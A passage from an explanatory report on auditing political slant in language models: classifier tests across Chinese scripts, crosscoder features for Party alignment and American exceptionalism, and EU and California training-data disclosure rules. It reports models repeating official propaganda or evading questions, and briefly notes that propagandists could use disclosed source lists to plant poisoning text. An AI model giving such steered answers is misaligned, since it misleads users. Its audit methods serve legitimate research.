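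The classifier's nearly perfect score on encyclopedia articles is a reason for caution. Many entries cover subjects like chemistry or football, where censors have little to delete, so the classifier must have relied on other differences, such as house style or mainland vocabulary. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its accuracy on news suggests it detects more than the differences between two encyclopedias. But the censored newspapers were also mainland publications, while the *New York Times* was not. The researchers converted all answers to simplified characters before classifying them, but that wouldn't change the words, and people in Taiwan and on the mainland use different words for everyday things like taxis. An answer in Taiwanese vocabulary might look uncensored whatever its politics. A better test would compare mainland posts that censors deleted with those they left up.

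When the requests were in Chinese, four of the seven models gave answers resembling censored text significantly more often in simplified characters than in traditional ones. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, which mainland censorship can't easily explain. The classifier labelled almost none of their simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of their traditional ones.

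Ahmed and colleagues also asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. If censorship alone caused the differences between scripts, they should disappear for these nouns. The researchers ran 56 tests on the sensitive subjects, covering four measures, seven models and two ways of asking, and found a significant difference in 32. When they ran the same tests on the random nouns, they found a significant difference in 18, though chance alone would produce about three. Something besides censorship must therefore explain part of the gap. Ahmed and colleagues list cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script as possible causes, but say they can't establish causation without knowing the models' training data.

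### Comparing features inside two models

A model's internal activity might reveal a political tendency that an auditor didn't think to ask about. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same text through both models and trained a crosscoder, software that breaks the activity of two models into a single dictionary of patterns, or features. They reserved one part of the dictionary for features found only in Qwen and another for features found only in Llama.

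Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda. When they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer instead of its usual refusal. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and when they strengthened it, Llama asserted American superiority rather than giving a balanced answer. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none when the researchers translated it into the other.

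These features are better evidence than correlations, because changing them changed the answers. But finding a feature only in Qwen doesn't show that Llama lacks the idea, since Llama may represent the Party's positions in some other way. The search also wasn't fully open-ended. Most features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out worrying ones, and earlier work had led them to expect the political ones.

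The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, in only two or three. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could have missed Llama's slant. A second comparison found a Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

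Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say whether the features came from the training corpus or from deliberate training. Comparing a base model with its chat version could help settle that, but in early tests their method struggled with such pairs.

### When a model calls a one-party state a democracy

Suppose the law in Dorvik's country allows only one party. An auditor asks a model, in the national language, whether the country is a democracy. It replies that it is, because the Party represents the whole people. Several causes could produce this answer:

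- **Removed text.** Censors deleted reports about banned parties and jailed candidates, so the model never learned about them.
- **Flooding.** Those reports are in the corpus, but official commentary far outnumbers them. Waight and colleagues' small model gave a similar answer about China after training on scripted news.
- **Post-training.** The developer trained the model to give this answer, or used example replies from another model that gives it.
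- **The language of the prompt.** The model learned different accounts in different languages, and the question brought out the local one. This explains when the answer appears, but not how the local account came to dominate.

The table lists what an auditor would expect to find for each cause. No study has tested all of these predictions on one model.

| Cause | With the law banning other parties in the prompt | Base model's answer | Training corpus |
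|---|---|---|---|
| Removed text | Often stops calling the country a democracy | Also calls it a democracy | Few or no reports of the ban |
| Flooding | More likely to keep calling it a democracy | Also calls it a democracy | Many reports of the ban, but far more official commentary |
| Post-training | Probably keeps calling it a democracy | Doesn't call it a democracy | No strong lean towards the official account |
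| Language of the prompt | Depends on what the model learned in that language | Changes with the language | Leans towards the official account mainly in one language |

The auditor should also check how the model uses the word "democracy". One way is to describe the same constitution under an invented country's name. If the model labels only the real country a democracy, the cause is probably something it learned about that country. If it labels both countries democracies, it is applying a broader idea of democracy, which is closer to a value.

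A model's answer may have several causes. A state that bans critical reports usually publishes favorable ones, and a developer in that country may also train its model to give the official answer. If the base model calls the country a democracy 60% of the time and the chat version does so 95% of the time, the corpus and post-training have probably both contributed.

An audit that only counted refusals would not flag this answer. It could even rate a model that repeats the official account as more open than one that refuses some questions and answers the rest neutrally, as with Qwen3.5 and GLM-4 in Frank's tests.

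A refusal count would also have misled someone studying Ahmed and colleagues' data, by suggesting more censorship in traditional Chinese characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in simplified ones. The seven models refused Chinese requests 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals, and the models refused most often on sexual subjects. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in refusals as possible evidence of censorship whichever script had more, which makes the measure hard to interpret.

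### What developers must disclose

An auditor who knew what a developer trained a model on could rule out some of these causes. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers that place new general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

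The form that developers must fill in comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for:

- the amount of text, in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens";
- the names of large public datasets;
- the top 10% of the websites the developer collected text from, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer);
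- the AI models that generated any of the training text.

The last item helps auditors trace steered answers. If a developer reports using text from DeepSeek or Qwen models, an auditor knows to check whether the new model has inherited their political answers.

A deliberate removal could still easily escape notice. On the form, developers report the size and general content of the training data after filtering. The section on removal covers only content that is illegal in the EU and excludes "data selection practices", so a developer who deleted every criticism of a government wouldn't have to report it there. Developers who used only part of a large public dataset are also supposed to describe their general approach to selecting it, but a vague phrase might be enough. A newspaper's absence from the list of websites could be a clue, but the newspaper might just be too small to be listed.

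Flooding could go unnoticed too, because developers don't have to disclose how much of their data comes from each source. And no summary can list reports that a state deleted before the developer collected its data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed form that gives little detail. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify the version. In the field for a list of websites, it gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety", but an auditor can't tell from the summary whether the filters affected political text or which languages they covered.

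Other developers have been similarly vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By 7 August, the count had risen to 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Two of the three researchers work at the lab, which mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None named the specific websites the developer had collected text from. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary, so the law had revealed almost nothing about the models whose political training has attracted the most attention.

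Enforcement may improve the summaries. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission has said the office won't check whether a developer used particular works, and stricter enforcement can't make developers disclose details the form doesn't require.

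California also has a training data disclosure law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions.

### Who decides what an unslanted corpus contains

Even a complete list of sources wouldn't show whether a corpus is slanted, because someone still has to decide what the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents should be. That ratio is about two to one in the pretraining corpora of Olmo, Falcon and Pythia.

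The researchers who measured the ratio don't recommend equal numbers, though the rule would be simple. They consider true political neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defenses of Nazism. A corpus could instead match public opinion, but the result would depend on which country the developer chose, and in a country with a controlled press, that control partly shapes opinion. Matching the web would preserve the influence governments and publishers have already had on it.

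Researchers have mostly made whatever comparisons were available, such as Baidu Baike with Wikipedia or DeepSeek's R1 with American models. These comparisons can show that two sources differ, but not that either is neutral. For example, researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, so it isn't a neutral baseline for measuring Qwen's slant.

In practice, developers decide which political content a model should learn from. Tilde chose which Russian subjects to delete, the Olmo team discarded examples with "Chinese political values", and Nous Research retrained Qwen towards Western ones. Each of these choices may be defensible.

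Testing for consistency lets auditors detect some slants without first defining a neutral corpus as a baseline. They could describe the same shooting to the model ten times, changing only the name of the government responsible. If the model condemns nine governments and excuses one, it has a slant. But a model that excused all ten would pass this test, even though most people would find its values worse.

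### How much developers should disclose

If no corpus can be neutral, the case for disclosure is stronger, because disclosure at least lets people judge the choices a developer made. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* argues that a corpus's composition needs to be "documented and legible" so that auditors can trace a model's behaviour to its source. The European Commission says disclosure helps companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and helps researchers study its limitations. It also lets copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the corpus enforce their rights.

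The main argument against full disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. A developer's choice of sources and filtering methods helps distinguish its models from a competitor's, and the Commission designed its form to protect such secrets. Publishing a whole corpus could also expose personal information and breach licences for copyrighted text.

Disclosure could also help people who want to misuse a model. A propagandist who knew which websites a developer relied on would know where to plant text. If a developer published a list of the hazardous science documents it had deleted, anyone trying to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning would know which documents to look for. That risk is much smaller for political text, where the list would mainly show whose views the developer had left out.

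A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing its filtering rules and the number of documents each rule removed, but not the documents. For hazardous subjects, it could describe the rules in general terms and show the details only to auditors. Tilde published much of this voluntarily. Otherwise, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that its propaganda filter had also removed other Russian writing.
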